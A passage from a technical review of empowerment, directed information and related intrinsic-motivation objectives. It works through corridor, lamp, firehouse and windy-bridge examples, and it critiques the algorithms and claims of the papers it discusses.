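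An agent can also gain empowerment by changing its body. In a second experiment, a simulated agent lived on a grid with a signal that weakened with distance from its source. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points and reported which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the points to raise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each point. For agents that started within 11 cells of the source, the best sensors were clusters that roughly located it. For agents that started 12 or more cells away, the best sensors were arcs that gave only its direction. Klyubin and colleagues think this hints at how a single principle could produce many kinds of sense organ. The evidence is limited because the algorithm selected for empowerment directly and the agents never had to survive.

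In the third experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. For part of the time, the researchers placed a book there, which changed how the tilt affected the reading. They then searched for a two-state memory, driven only by the robot's own actions and readings, that would maximise its empowerment. Where knowing about the book would have helped, the search tended to find memories that recorded whether the book was there. Knowledge can thus raise empowerment even when the agent's position and body stay the same.

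### Evidence from children and adults

Psychologists have begun to test whether people value influence for its own sake. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to control a lamp. A dimmer dial gives more influence than an on-off switch because it allows many brightness levels. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives less influence than the switch, however many levels it has.

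In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned stars into other stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. The first machine always made stars of the same size, the second made stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third made stars of random sizes. With three slots to choose from, the second machine has an empowerment of 1.58 bits and the other two have none. Empowerment therefore predicts that participants will prefer the second machine and have no preference between the other two.

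The experimenters asked which machine the participants would keep if they had to "work to make new things". The second machine was the favourite, chosen by 49 percent of children and 75 percent of adults. The tie did not appear, since both groups chose the random machine least often. When the experimenters asked about playing instead, 59 percent of adults still chose the second machine, while the children's choices were spread about evenly. Both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for work.

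In other tasks, participants had to produce particular results. When each machine gained a new, extra-small slot, 46 percent of children and 81 percent of adults used the right one to make an extra-small star, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled a star's size but set its brightness at random, while the other controlled brightness but set size at random. About 73 percent of children and 80 percent of adults kept the size machine when the goal was to make things bigger.

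These results show that people, including young children, can tell control from variety and know which one they need. They are weaker evidence for a drive towards influence, because most of the tasks came with a goal, and anyone who wants an extra-small star should pick the machine that reliably makes one. The children's preference disappeared on the play question, which came closest to having no goal.

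Older work with infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, gives better evidence on this point. In experiments that Carolyn Rovee-Collier described in 1979, a ribbon joined a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. A 2023 study found that infants alternate between kicking and lying still. Alternating produces less movement than constant kicking but makes the effect of the kicks much easier to see. Constant kicking, like always pressing "on", would carry no information. If influence rewards these babies, that influence is effective empowerment, because they use their control as well as having it.

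### What an option is worth

In this theory, an option is an end state that the agent can bring about within its horizon and distinguish from the others. All options count equally. Someone who can open any one of eight empty cupboards has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone who can go to either a hospital or a pharmacy has 1 bit. The cupboards give more empowerment even if the person is ill. Harmful outcomes count too, so a button that floods the house adds as much empowerment as a tap that fills the bath. The companion paper from 2005 accepts a mild case of this. If an agent in a dark place can produce a flash that its eyes can see, maximising empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash is useful.

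Klyubin and colleagues admit that a designer might want the pole to fall to the right, which an agent that maximises empowerment will prevent. They answer that an upright pole is still the best place to start, because the agent can easily let it fall but cannot raise it again. This argument supports empowerment as preparation for a goal, and some other rule must take over once the goal is known.

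They also argue that a longer horizon captures some of the missing value. A predator that chases its prey uses time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short run. If it eats, it lives longer and can do more, so over a long enough horizon the chase raises its empowerment. Food then has value as a means to later options. Empowerment still gives no value to what an agent or its owner wants for its own sake. In a small world, a horizon long enough to include the meal may also give every place the same empowerment.

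## Maximising directed information step by step: the recursion and its solution

Empowerment gives each state a score, and the agent needs a separate rule to turn those scores into actions. Directed information measures the effect of the policy the agent is following, so maximising it produces a policy the agent can use without a second rule.

Capdepuy stated the maximisation in his thesis. He calls a channel *interleaved* if its output includes every state on the way and not only the last one. From a starting state $s$, the closed-loop capacity of $n$ actions is then

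$$C_n(s) = \max_{\pi} I(A \to S \mid S_1 = s).$$

The maximum is over all policies available to the agent, and these depend on whether it can see the intermediate states and remember its earlier actions. Capdepuy did not develop this definition further, and the rest of his thesis uses channels with a single action or without feedback.

In the same year, *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (Naiss and Permuter, 2010) gave an algorithm for calculating such a maximum. Each round starts with the last action and works back to the first, improving the probabilities for one action at a time while holding the rest fixed. Naiss and Permuter prove that the rounds converge to the maximum. But the algorithm treats every possible history separately, and with three actions and three states there are $9^{10}$ possible histories of ten steps, or about 3.5 billion.

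### A Bellman equation in bits

Tiomkin and Tishby avoid the long histories by using the Markov property. When the agent sees the state, the directed information is a sum of one-step terms $I(A_t; S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$, and the future depends on the past only through the present state. Let $V_n(s)$ be the directed information that a policy sends in $n$ steps from state $s$. Separating the first step from the others gives

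$$V_n(s) = I(A; S' \mid s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s'), \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The value of a state is the information sent by the next action plus the expected value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation with information in place of reward. The same paper derives a companion recursion for the information that flows from states to actions.

An ordinary reward, such as a point for picking up a can, stays the same however often the agent earns it, but the information in an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it. An action therefore contributes less information as it becomes more common. Always taking the best action in each state, which is the usual solution to a Bellman equation, would give zero bits at every step.

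### Three equations that depend on one another

Suppose an observer sees the agent move from $s$ to $s'$ and guesses which action it took. Let $q(a \mid s, s')$ be the probability that the observer gives to action $a$. Tiomkin and Tishby call this the *inverse channel*, since it runs from the result back to the cause. The information in one step is the average gain in the observer's guess over the policy itself:

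$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \log_2 \frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

This equation holds if the observer guesses as well as possible. Any worse guess makes the right side smaller, so we can maximise over $q$ and $\pi$ together without changing the answer. We can therefore improve each in turn.

With $q$ and the values of the next states held fixed, the quantity to maximise in state $s$ is

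$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[G(a) - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)\bigr], \qquad G(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s') + V(s')\bigr].$$

An action has a high $G$ if its results identify it and lead to valuable states. The second term in the brackets is larger for rare actions. The best compromise makes each probability proportional to $2^{G(a)}$. The solution therefore has to satisfy three equations at once:

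1. The inverse channel follows from the policy by Bayes' rule: $q(a \mid s, s') = \dfrac{p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$.
2. The value follows from the policy and the next values: $V(s) = I(A; S' \mid s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$.
3. The policy follows from the inverse channel and the next values: $\pi(a \mid s) = \dfrac{2^{G(a)}}{\sum_b 2^{G(b)}}$.

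Tiomkin and Tishby start with a guess and go through the three equations repeatedly until the numbers settle. Putting the first equation into the third shows how this extends the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Each round multiplies the old probability of an action by

$$2^{\,d(a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) V(s')}$$

and rescales. Here $d(a)$ is, as before, how much the results of action $a$ stand out from the average result. Without the second term in the exponent, this is exactly the ordinary algorithm. With it, the agent will take an action with unremarkable results if the action leads somewhere with more choice.

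At the solution, the sum in the exponent is the same for every action the agent uses, and it equals the value of the state. For a fixed number of steps, the solution is also the true maximum, because the one-step information in each state has a single peak as a function of the action probabilities, and adding the expected next value doesn't create another. The steps can therefore be solved one at a time, from last to first. For the version that updates everything together over a long horizon, Tiomkin and Tishby show convergence by simulation but don't prove it.

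### The corridor, worked through

Capdepuy's line of three cells, where the agent can step left, step right or stay, has no noise. The observer can always tell which cell the agent chose, so $\log_2 q$ is zero for any action with a result of its own. At the left end, "left" and "stay" both leave the agent where it is, and they act as one option. The third equation then makes the probability of moving to a cell proportional to $2^{V}$ for that cell, and the value of a state becomes

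$$2^{V_n(s)} = \sum_{s' \text{ within one move}} 2^{V_{n-1}(s')}.$$

This is a rule for counting paths. The number of paths from a cell is the sum of the numbers of paths from the cells that the agent can move to next.

| Moves left | Paths from either end | Value (bits) | Paths from the middle | Value (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 7 | 2.81 | 0.49 |
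| 3 | 12 | 3.58 | 17 | 4.09 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 29 | 4.86 | 41 | 5.36 | 0.50 |

When the agent is in the middle cell with two moves left, it stays with probability 3/7 and steps to each side with probability 2/7. This sends 1.557 bits on the first move and an average of 1.251 on the second, for a total of 2.807. Choosing equally among the three cells would send 1.585 bits on the first move but an average of only 1.195 on the second, for a total of 2.780, because the agent would more often start its last move in an end cell. The agent gives up a little information on the first move to send more on the second, which makes all seven paths equally likely.

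Over many moves, the number of paths grows by a factor of $1 + \sqrt{2}$ per move, which gives a rate of about 1.27 bits per move. An agent that follows the long-run policy spends half its time in the middle cell and a quarter at each end. An agent that chose equally among the cells it could reach would send 1.25 bits per move.

### Trajectories, not destinations

The maximum counts, on a logarithmic scale, the trajectories that an observer can tell apart. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it in these terms and use it as their closed-loop empowerment, in the spirit of the process empowerment of 2025. Tiomkin and Tishby write instead that it gives the largest number of states that the agent can achieve by its actions, but the corridor is a counterexample. Two-step empowerment, which counts the cells within reach, is $\log_2 3$ everywhere in the corridor, while the recursion gives 2.32 bits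 at the ends and 2.81 in the middle. In a noisy world, $2^{V}$ is an effective number of trajectories and need not be a whole number.

The distinction can reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has ten steps and can go either to a junction with eight one-way doors, each leading to a sealed cell, or to a lamp with perfectly reliable "on" and "off" buttons. Empowerment over ten steps is 3 bits at the junction and 1 bit at the lamp, because the lamp can only end up on or off. Directed information is still 3 bits at the junction, since the agent makes only one choice there. At the lamp it is 10 bits, one for each press, so an agent that maximises directed information will go to the lamp and flick it on and off.

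On the hill with four one-way trails, an agent has no further choices once it leaves the summit. An agent that maximises information over a single step leaves with probability 4/5. Over ten steps there are 41 possible trajectories, because the agent can take any of the four trails at any of the ten steps or never leave. It follows each with equal probability, so it leaves on the first step with probability only 4/41, but has left by the end of the tenth with probability 40/41. Looking further ahead makes the agent slower to give up its options, but it still almost always leaves, whereas an agent that seeks potential empowerment stays at the summit.

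Physicists arrived at the same policy from another direction. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, asked how a particle should hop around a network if every path of a given length between two given points is to be equally likely. Let $\psi_i$ be the long-run share of paths that start at point $i$, up to a common factor, and $\lambda$ the factor by which the number of paths grows per step. The particle must then hop from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ with probability

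$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}.$$

For the corridor, $\lambda$ is $1 + \sqrt 2$ and $\psi$ has the proportions $1 : \sqrt 2 : 1$, which reproduces the long-run policy above. Burda and colleagues call this walk the *maximal entropy random walk* and prove that no other walk exceeds its entropy of $\log \lambda$ per step. In a noiseless world whose moves work in both directions, it is the long-run solution of Tiomkin and Tishby's equations.

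Burda and colleagues took a square grid of 40 by 40 points, joined at opposite edges, and removed a small fraction of the links at random. An ordinary walker, which picks each neighbour with equal probability, visits a point with a missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. The maximal entropy walker instead concentrates in one nearly circular region without missing links. They argue that this happens for any fraction of missing links, however small, if the grid is large enough. The walker stays for a while in smaller regions without missing links before it finds a larger one. In a city with scattered roadworks, an agent that maximised directed information over a long horizon would likewise spend almost all its time in the largest district that had none.

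### The firehouse

Tiomkin and Tishby tested their equations on the firehouse problem, where the planner must choose a site without knowing which block will burn. They modelled two cities as grids, one open and one with walls at right angles, and the fire engine as an agent moving across the grid. For every block, they calculated the average shortest-path length to all the others and, separately, the maximum directed information over a long horizon.

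The two maps have similar patterns, and in the open city the best block is the same on both. The maps were compared only by eye, for two cities, without a correlation coefficient or a measure of how much longer the engines would take from the block chosen by maximising directed information. The open city is also an easy test, because its central block has the shortest average distance by symmetry, and almost any measure that falls near the edges would be highest there.

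The two measures can give very different results in a less regular city. Take a square of three by three blocks with a street 20 blocks long running east from the middle of its eastern side, and let the engine stay or move to any adjacent block. The best site for the firehouse is the sixth block of the street, with an average distance of 6.75 blocks, compared with 8.64 from the centre of the square. But with two moves, the engine has 22 trajectories from the centre of the square and only 9 from the sixth block. Over long horizons, the gap in directed information grows to about 8 bits. Directed information is higher in the square because the engine has more ways to drive around there, and the measure gives no weight to the number of distinct blocks in the street.

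Average distance and $\psi$ are two kinds of centrality in network theory. Average distance measures how close a point is to everywhere else. $\psi$ is *eigenvector centrality* (*Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions revealed through the large deviations*, 2020), which is high for points whose neighbours also have many well-connected neighbours. Points with a low average distance often have a high $\psi$, which explains the match in the firehouse maps, but neither quantity determines the other.

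Tiomkin and Tishby also argue that their method needs less computation. Each round takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of blocks times the number of actions, and in their runs the number of rounds grew more slowly than the number of blocks. They compare this with standard algorithms for finding all shortest paths, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of blocks. On a grid, though, the computation for an ordinary search outwards from each block grows only with the square. Their method may still save enough computation to be worthwhile for a very large city, but it approximates a quantity that the search calculates exactly.

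### The missing discount

Tiomkin and Tishby include a discount $\gamma$ in their recursion for reward but not in the one for information. The total information therefore grows without bound wherever the agent keeps a steady supply of choices. Over an infinite horizon, every cell of the corridor is worth infinitely many bits, and so is a lamp with a working switch, so the agent can't rank them.

In the corridor, the growth per step approaches 1.27 bits, and the difference between the middle and the ends approaches half a bit. An agent could use the differences alone to decide where to go. But Tiomkin and Tishby stop iterating when the directed information changes by less than one part in a million between rounds. If a computer iterated the equations as written, each round would add 1.27 bits to a total of about 1.27 bits times the number of rounds so far. The relative change would be one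 divided by the number of rounds, so the program would stop after about a million rounds because the total had become large. Tiomkin and Tishby do not mention a correction for this growth.

A discount solves the problem by multiplying the next value by $\gamma$:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \Bigl[ I(A; S' \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{a, s'} \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Bigr].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle of the corridor is worth 12.97 bits and each end 12.46, and iteration meets the same stopping rule after about 110 rounds. The values no longer count paths exactly, because later choices contribute less. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) proves that a related recursion, which combines reward with empowerment, has unique optimal values and that iteration converges to them.

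Another solution is to drop the values and maximise the long-run rate. Communication theorists study channels in which each output becomes the next state, as in a Markov decision process whose state the agent can see. Permuter, Asnani and Weissman (2013) named these POST channels, for "previous output is the state", in *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback*. If a sender can get from any state to any other, the best long-run rate is the maximum of $I(A; S' \mid S)$ over all joint distributions of states and actions that leave the distribution of states unchanged after a step. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2026) note in *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Approximately Memoryless Surjective POST Channels* that this is a convex problem, which standard software can solve without a stopping rule of this kind. The solution is a policy and a single rate for the whole world, which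 suits an agent that will act forever but can't be used to choose where to build the firehouse, because a single rate doesn't distinguish between locations.

### Rewarding variety instead of influence

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a close relative of this objective. According to their *maximum occupancy principle*, the aim of behaviour is to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. Food and safety matter only because they allow the agent to keep moving. The reward for a step is

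$$\alpha\, H(A \mid s) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s, a),$$

where the first term is the unpredictability of the action and the second is the unpredictability of its result. The weight $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is zero or positive. The agent maximises the discounted sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only measure that gives more credit to rarer paths, varies smoothly and adds up from step to step. They also prove that their version of the Bellman equation has one solution and that iteration finds it.

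If there is no noise and every action has a different result, the second term is zero and the observer can always identify the action. The one-step information is then also $H(A \mid s)$, so with $\alpha = 1$ and the same discount, the two objectives produce identical behaviour. They differ when some actions have the same result. If an agent in the corridor has three actions in every cell, it has nine two-action sequences wherever it starts, so maximising action entropy gives it no reason to prefer the middle. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this in their grid worlds by removing moves into walls from the list of actions, which is unnecessary with directed information.

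Noise increases the difference between the objectives. The table shows the credit per step for an agent that presses the "on" and "off" buttons of a lamp equally often, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Situation | Directed information | Occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Occupancy, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buttons always work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The buttons work nine times in ten | 0.531 | 1 | 1.469 |
| The buttons are dead and the lamp never changes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
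| The buttons are dead and the lamp flickers at random | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With $\beta = 1$, the broken lamp is the best of the four. Even with $\beta = 0$, the agent gets full credit for pressing dead buttons. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remark that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment. With $\beta = -1$, the credits would be 1, 0.531, 1 and 0, which match directed information in every row but the third. Subtracting the noise stops the agent from being drawn to a flickering lamp, but the agent still gets credit for choosing between actions that make no difference.

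They tested the effect of noise in a grid world with four rooms. The agent lost a unit of energy at each step, refilled at food sources in the corners and died if it ran out. In one room its actions had no effect, and it jumped at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there. Agents with a larger $\gamma$ spent less, because an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably get to food. The jumps would add nothing to directed information, whatever the discount factor.

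Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do not regard the attraction to noise as simply a flaw, since people sometimes prefer noise too. In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence confining a pet that moved at random. With $\beta = 0$ the fence was open about half the time. With $\beta = 1$ it was open nearly always, because the pet's wandering counted towards the agent's reward. They call this a basic form of altruism. This behaviour comes from the same term that draws an agent into the noisy room. Directed information has no such term, so an agent that maximises it would treat the pet's random steps as noise.

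### Does the agent become predictable?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues criticise empowerment on two grounds. The first is that it does not add up over steps, so it can't serve as a reward that an agent accumulates. Their proof compares the ordinary mutual information between two actions and two states with the sum of the one-step terms. In their counterexample, the first action leads to either of two states with equal probability. In one state, the agent picks at random between two actions, and in the other it always takes a third. The two quantities differ by one bit.

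The conservation law from the theory of directed information explains the missing bit. The agent's second action reveals which state it saw, and ordinary mutual information includes this flow from states to actions. The sum of one-step terms, which is the quantity in Tiomkin and Tishby's recursion, leaves it out. The proof therefore rules out an additive form only for ordinary mutual information, since directed information is defined as a sum of one-step terms.

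Their second criticism is that empowered agents "collapse" to deterministic behaviour. In the four-room world, their empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. When controlling a cart with a pole, it kept the pole close to upright. The agent that maximised occupancy visited all four rooms and swung the pole from side to side.

The result follows from the empowerment agent's design. The agent followed the greedy rule that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used in 2008, with five-step open-loop empowerment in the grid world, and chose at random only to break ties. The criticism therefore applies fairly to much of the literature. It shows that an agent moving towards states of high potential empowerment becomes predictable once it reaches them.

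The criticism does not apply to an agent that maximises its own directed information. If the agent always takes the same action in each state, an observer who sees the states learns nothing from the actions, and every term in the recursion is zero. The maximising agent therefore has to randomise wherever its choice of action can make a difference. In the corridor, the greedy agent walks to the middle and stops, while the agent that solves the recursion keeps moving between all three cells. If we removed the duplicate action at each end, it would behave the same way as an agent maximising action entropy with the same discount.

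The agent will still act predictably when most actions would leave it with fewer future choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this in their agent, which wandered when it had plenty of energy and headed straight for food when it was nearly out. In another experiment, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going in each direction about equally often. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90 percent of the time.

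### Why the agent stays alive

Neither objective includes survival, but maximising either one usually keeps the agent alive. Suppose an agent has a lamp with two reliable buttons and stands beside a ledge. Stepping off the ledge is fatal, and a dead agent has no further choices, so death is worth zero bits. With a discount of 0.9, being alive is worth about 10 bits. Under the policy formula, the agent steps off about once in a thousand steps. With a discount of 0.98, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used for the mouse and the cart, being alive is worth about 50 bits, and the probability of stepping off falls to about one in a million billion.

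The agent avoids death only because death takes away its later choices, and a more short-sighted agent gives those choices less weight. Because a rare action carries information, the agent never rules out the ledge entirely. A designer who wanted guaranteed safety would have to add it separately.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that maximum occupancy produces survival only because of how its authors model death. In their simulations, a dead agent stays in one state forever, with zero entropy. But a real body decays when it dies, and its matter spreads out into a far greater variety of arrangements. Kiefer argues that death ought to attract an agent that maximises only entropy. The simulated agent avoids death because the model assumes from the start that there is an agent with a set of actions, separate from its surroundings. Kiefer regards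 this assumption as a hidden constraint that accounts for much of the result.

The objection is strongest against the state entropy term, which would reward decay if the model included decay. Most of the experiments set $\beta$ to zero and reward only the variety of actions, and a dead agent has no actions. The second part of Kiefer's argument still applies to these experiments, because someone has to specify which actions exist and when they stop being available.

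Directed information works better when there is decay. However random the decay is, the agent's choices no longer affect it, so the agent sends zero bits. The model must include the fact that a dead agent's actions have no effect, but it doesn't have to treat death as orderly or remove any actions from the list. If the model left out that fact, the only difference the agent would see between the lamp and the ledge would be one more distinguishable outcome.

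## Letting the probing actions react to events

An agent that maximises directed information sees each state before it chooses the next action. In most work on empowerment, however, the probing actions are open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and can't react to what it sees. This doesn't affect an agent's empowerment in a world without noise, where the agent can work out beforehand everything it would see, but in a noisy world it can make an agent look much weaker than it is.

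When the lamp is off and its toggle works half the time, one-step empowerment is 0.322 bits. More steps don't raise empowerment as long as the agent uses scripts. Any script with at least one press has a 50% chance of ending with the lamp on, so the final state can only help an observer distinguish scripts with a press from the one without.

An agent that watches the lamp can send more information. To turn the lamp on, it presses until the lamp lights and then stops. To keep the lamp off, it never presses. With two steps, the plan for turning the lamp on works three times in four, and the agent can send 0.558 bits by choosing between the two plans. With three steps it can send 0.723 bits, and with ten steps 0.994, almost as much as with a reliable switch.

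*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) compares two robots that have to cross a narrow bridge in a strong wind. One is blindfolded and follows a plan it made beforehand, while the other sees where the wind has pushed it and corrects its course. Open-loop empowerment rates every agent as if, like the blindfolded robot, it had to follow a fixed plan without seeing what happens along the way.

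### Process empowerment

Tiomkin and colleagues replace the scripts with feedback policies, which choose each probing action in the light of all the states and actions so far. They define *process empowerment* as

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{proc}}_n(s) = \max_{\pi} I(S_{n+1};\; S_{2:n},\, A_{1:n} \mid S_1 = s).$$

This is the most information about the final state that an observer can get from the actions and the intermediate states together. The actions are still only for probing, and the agent chooses its real steps by the same greedy rule as before.

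In a Markov decision process the formula becomes much simpler, because the final state depends only on the state and action just before it. For any policy, the information is

$$H(S_{n+1} \mid S_1 = s) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, A_n,\, S_1 = s).$$

The first term is the variety of final states, and the second is the noise in the last step. Open-loop empowerment also subtracts the noise in the earlier steps.

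If the world has no noise, the second term is zero and both measures equal the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach. They also agree when the agent takes only one action, since there are then no intermediate states.

### The alternating algorithm

Tiomkin and colleagues calculate process empowerment by extending the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from one mixture of scripts to a set of policies, one for each step. They call this the alternating Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

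1. Start with random policies.
2. Work out the reverse channel $q(s_{2:n}, a_{1:n} \mid s_{n+1})$, which is how likely each history is for an observer who sees only the final state.
3. For each step $t$ and each history up to that point, make the probability of action $a_t$ proportional to $2^{F + P}$.
4. Return to step 2 with the new policies, and stop when they hardly change any more.

The exponent has two parts. Let "past" mean everything up to and including $a_t$, and "future" the later actions and intermediate states. Then

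$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(\text{future} \mid \text{past}, s_{n+1})}{p(\text{future} \mid \text{past})}\right], \qquad P = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 q(\text{past} \mid s_{n+1})\bigr].$$

The future term $F$ is the information that the remaining steps will carry about the final state. The past term $P$ is high if what has happened so far can be clearly inferred from the final state. An action therefore becomes more likely if it leaves much of the final state undecided, or if its effects will still be visible at the end. $F$ is zero for the last action because no steps remain between it and the final state.

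Suppose the agent has two steps at the faulty toggle and starts with even odds of pressing at each. The lamp ends up on with probability 3/8, and the information is 0.454 bits. One round, working from the last step to the first, lowers the probability of a second press to 0.39 if the lamp is off and 0.28 if it is on. The probability of a first press rises to 0.54, and the information rises to 0.594 bits. Further rounds approach a limit in which the agent always presses at the first step and never at the second, and the information is one bit.

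### One best value, many best policies

Tiomkin and colleagues write that the solution is unique because the mutual information is "convex" in the product of the policies, but the correct word is "concave". For a fixed channel, mutual information is a concave function of the input distribution. Here the channel leads from histories to final states, and the probabilities of the histories change in proportion to the product of the policies. A concave function has no lower peaks where a maximisation algorithm could get stuck, while a convex one can have a separate peak at every corner of its domain.

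Concavity makes the maximum value unique, but several policies can reach it because a concave function can have a flat top. In a noiseless grid, for instance, an agent can split probability between two routes to the same cell in any proportion without changing the information. Naiss and Permuter found another example when they tested their algorithm for directed information on a binary channel with an error probability of 0.3. The algorithm reached the correct capacity of 0.1187 bits with an uneven mixture of inputs, although an even mixture does equally well.

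Having several best policies does no harm if the agent needs only a score for each state. But a researcher who wants to know how an agent would use its influence could get different answers from different starting points.

Naiss and Permuter prove convergence when each round updates the policies from the last action to the first, an order they use because the best choice at each step depends on the later policies. Tiomkin and colleagues allow any order and suggest updating all the policies in parallel to save time. Their appendix derives the equations that a solution has to satisfy, but doesn't prove that updates in an arbitrary order will reach one.

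### Credit for chance

The best policy for the faulty toggle is always to press once and then do nothing. An observer learns nothing about the agent's choices from the final state, yet the policy scores a full bit, more than the 0.558 bits the agent could send by choosing between light and darkness. The score comes from the uncertain result of the first press. The formula groups the intermediate state with the actions, so the measure treats the random outcome of that press as if it were part of the agent's input.

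The effect is easiest to see when the actions do nothing. Suppose a coin falls during the first step and then stays where it is, whatever the agent does. The final state is the same as the intermediate state, so $I(S_3; S_2, A_1, A_2)$ is 1 bit, but the directed information from actions to states is zero.

A roulette wheel with 37 numbers that spins once and keeps its result would give a process empowerment of $\log_2 37$, or 5.21 bits. A greedy agent that looked two steps ahead would leave a perfectly reliable lamp, which gives 1 bit, to stand beside a wheel that was about to spin. The screen of dots that changes at random at every step would not attract it, since the final picture does not depend on the previous one. Process empowerment thus excludes noise that is renewed in the last step but counts noise that lasts.

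The table shows the value of each measure for two steps, in bits. "Closed-loop endpoint" is the maximum information the final state can carry about which feedback policy the agent chose before it started.

| World | Open-loop endpoint | Closed-loop endpoint | Process | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with reliable buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp with the faulty toggle | 0.322 | 0.558 | 1 | 0.644 |
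| Coin that falls once and stays | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Screen that changes at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tiomkin and colleagues point out that their measure includes the influence of "process noise", the randomness that the policies encounter in the environment. They suggest that one could isolate the effect of the actions by removing the intermediate states from inside the logarithm while still averaging over policies that respond to those states. They regard this definition as purer, but chose the measure that includes process noise because it suits a Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and they had no equally convenient method for the purer one.

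The alternative may not solve the problem. If the probabilities left inside the logarithm are ordinary conditional ones, the objective becomes $I(S_{n+1}; A_{1:n} \mid S_1 = s)$, which an agent can raise by copying. After the coin falls, the agent can choose a second action that matches the result. The actions then reveal the final state, and the score is 1 bit again. An agent could raise mutual information in the same way by holding up cards that repeated earlier tosses.

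A choice made before the first step can't depend on how a later coin flip lands. The closed-loop endpoint measure relies on this. The measure is the potential empowerment of Ji and colleagues with a fixed horizon, the maximum of $I(Z; S_{n+1} \mid S_1 = s)$ over sets of skills with labels $Z$. They show that the agent can draw its labels uniformly without lowering this maximum, because it can assign a larger share of the labels to a policy that it should use more often.

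### Wind, obstacles and a bad driver

Tiomkin and colleagues compared open-loop and process empowerment in three simulated worlds. In the first, Windy Bridge, a three-cell bridge with water on both sides connects a narrow strip of land on the left to a large open area on the right. The agent can step in four directions, but with probability $\alpha$ the wind instead moves it to a random neighbouring cell. An agent that falls into the water can no longer affect anything.

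With $\alpha = 0.3$, open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge and rises again only in the second half. Most scripts that start on the left finish in the water, so the open area beyond barely affects the result. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays where it is. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge and averages 2.49 nats over all cells. A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.59 bits, or about 12 equally likely outcomes.

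Without wind, the two averages are identical, as they should be. Both fall as the wind gets stronger, but open-loop empowerment falls faster. Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the growing gap to feedback, which lets the agent correct for the wind.

Feedback probably explains part of the gap between the two curves, since a policy that reacts can steer away from the water. But the randomness of the wind also widens the gap. If $\alpha$ were 1, the agent would drift at random and its actions would have no effect. In open ground its process empowerment would still be 1 bit over two steps and 2.06 bits over four, while its open-loop empowerment would be zero. A comparison with the closed-loop endpoint measure would separate the effects of control and chance, but Tiomkin and colleagues do not make one.

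The other two experiments are about behaviour. Tiomkin and colleagues start with an "oracle", a ready-made solution to an easier version of a task, and use empowerment to correct it when conditions get worse. The agent's state is its position and velocity, and its actions can change only the velocity. At each step, noise moves the agent at random with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, with probability $\zeta$, the agent takes the action that most increases its empowerment, and it follows the oracle the rest of the time.

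In Hallway, the oracle always heads right, which would work in an empty corridor. A horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle traps an agent that follows the oracle from one of the three starting rows. Without noise, adding either kind of empowerment gets the agent around the obstacle, because an agent stuck in the horseshoe has few options. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.2, open-loop empowerment no longer helps, but process empowerment with the same planning horizon still gets the agent past it.

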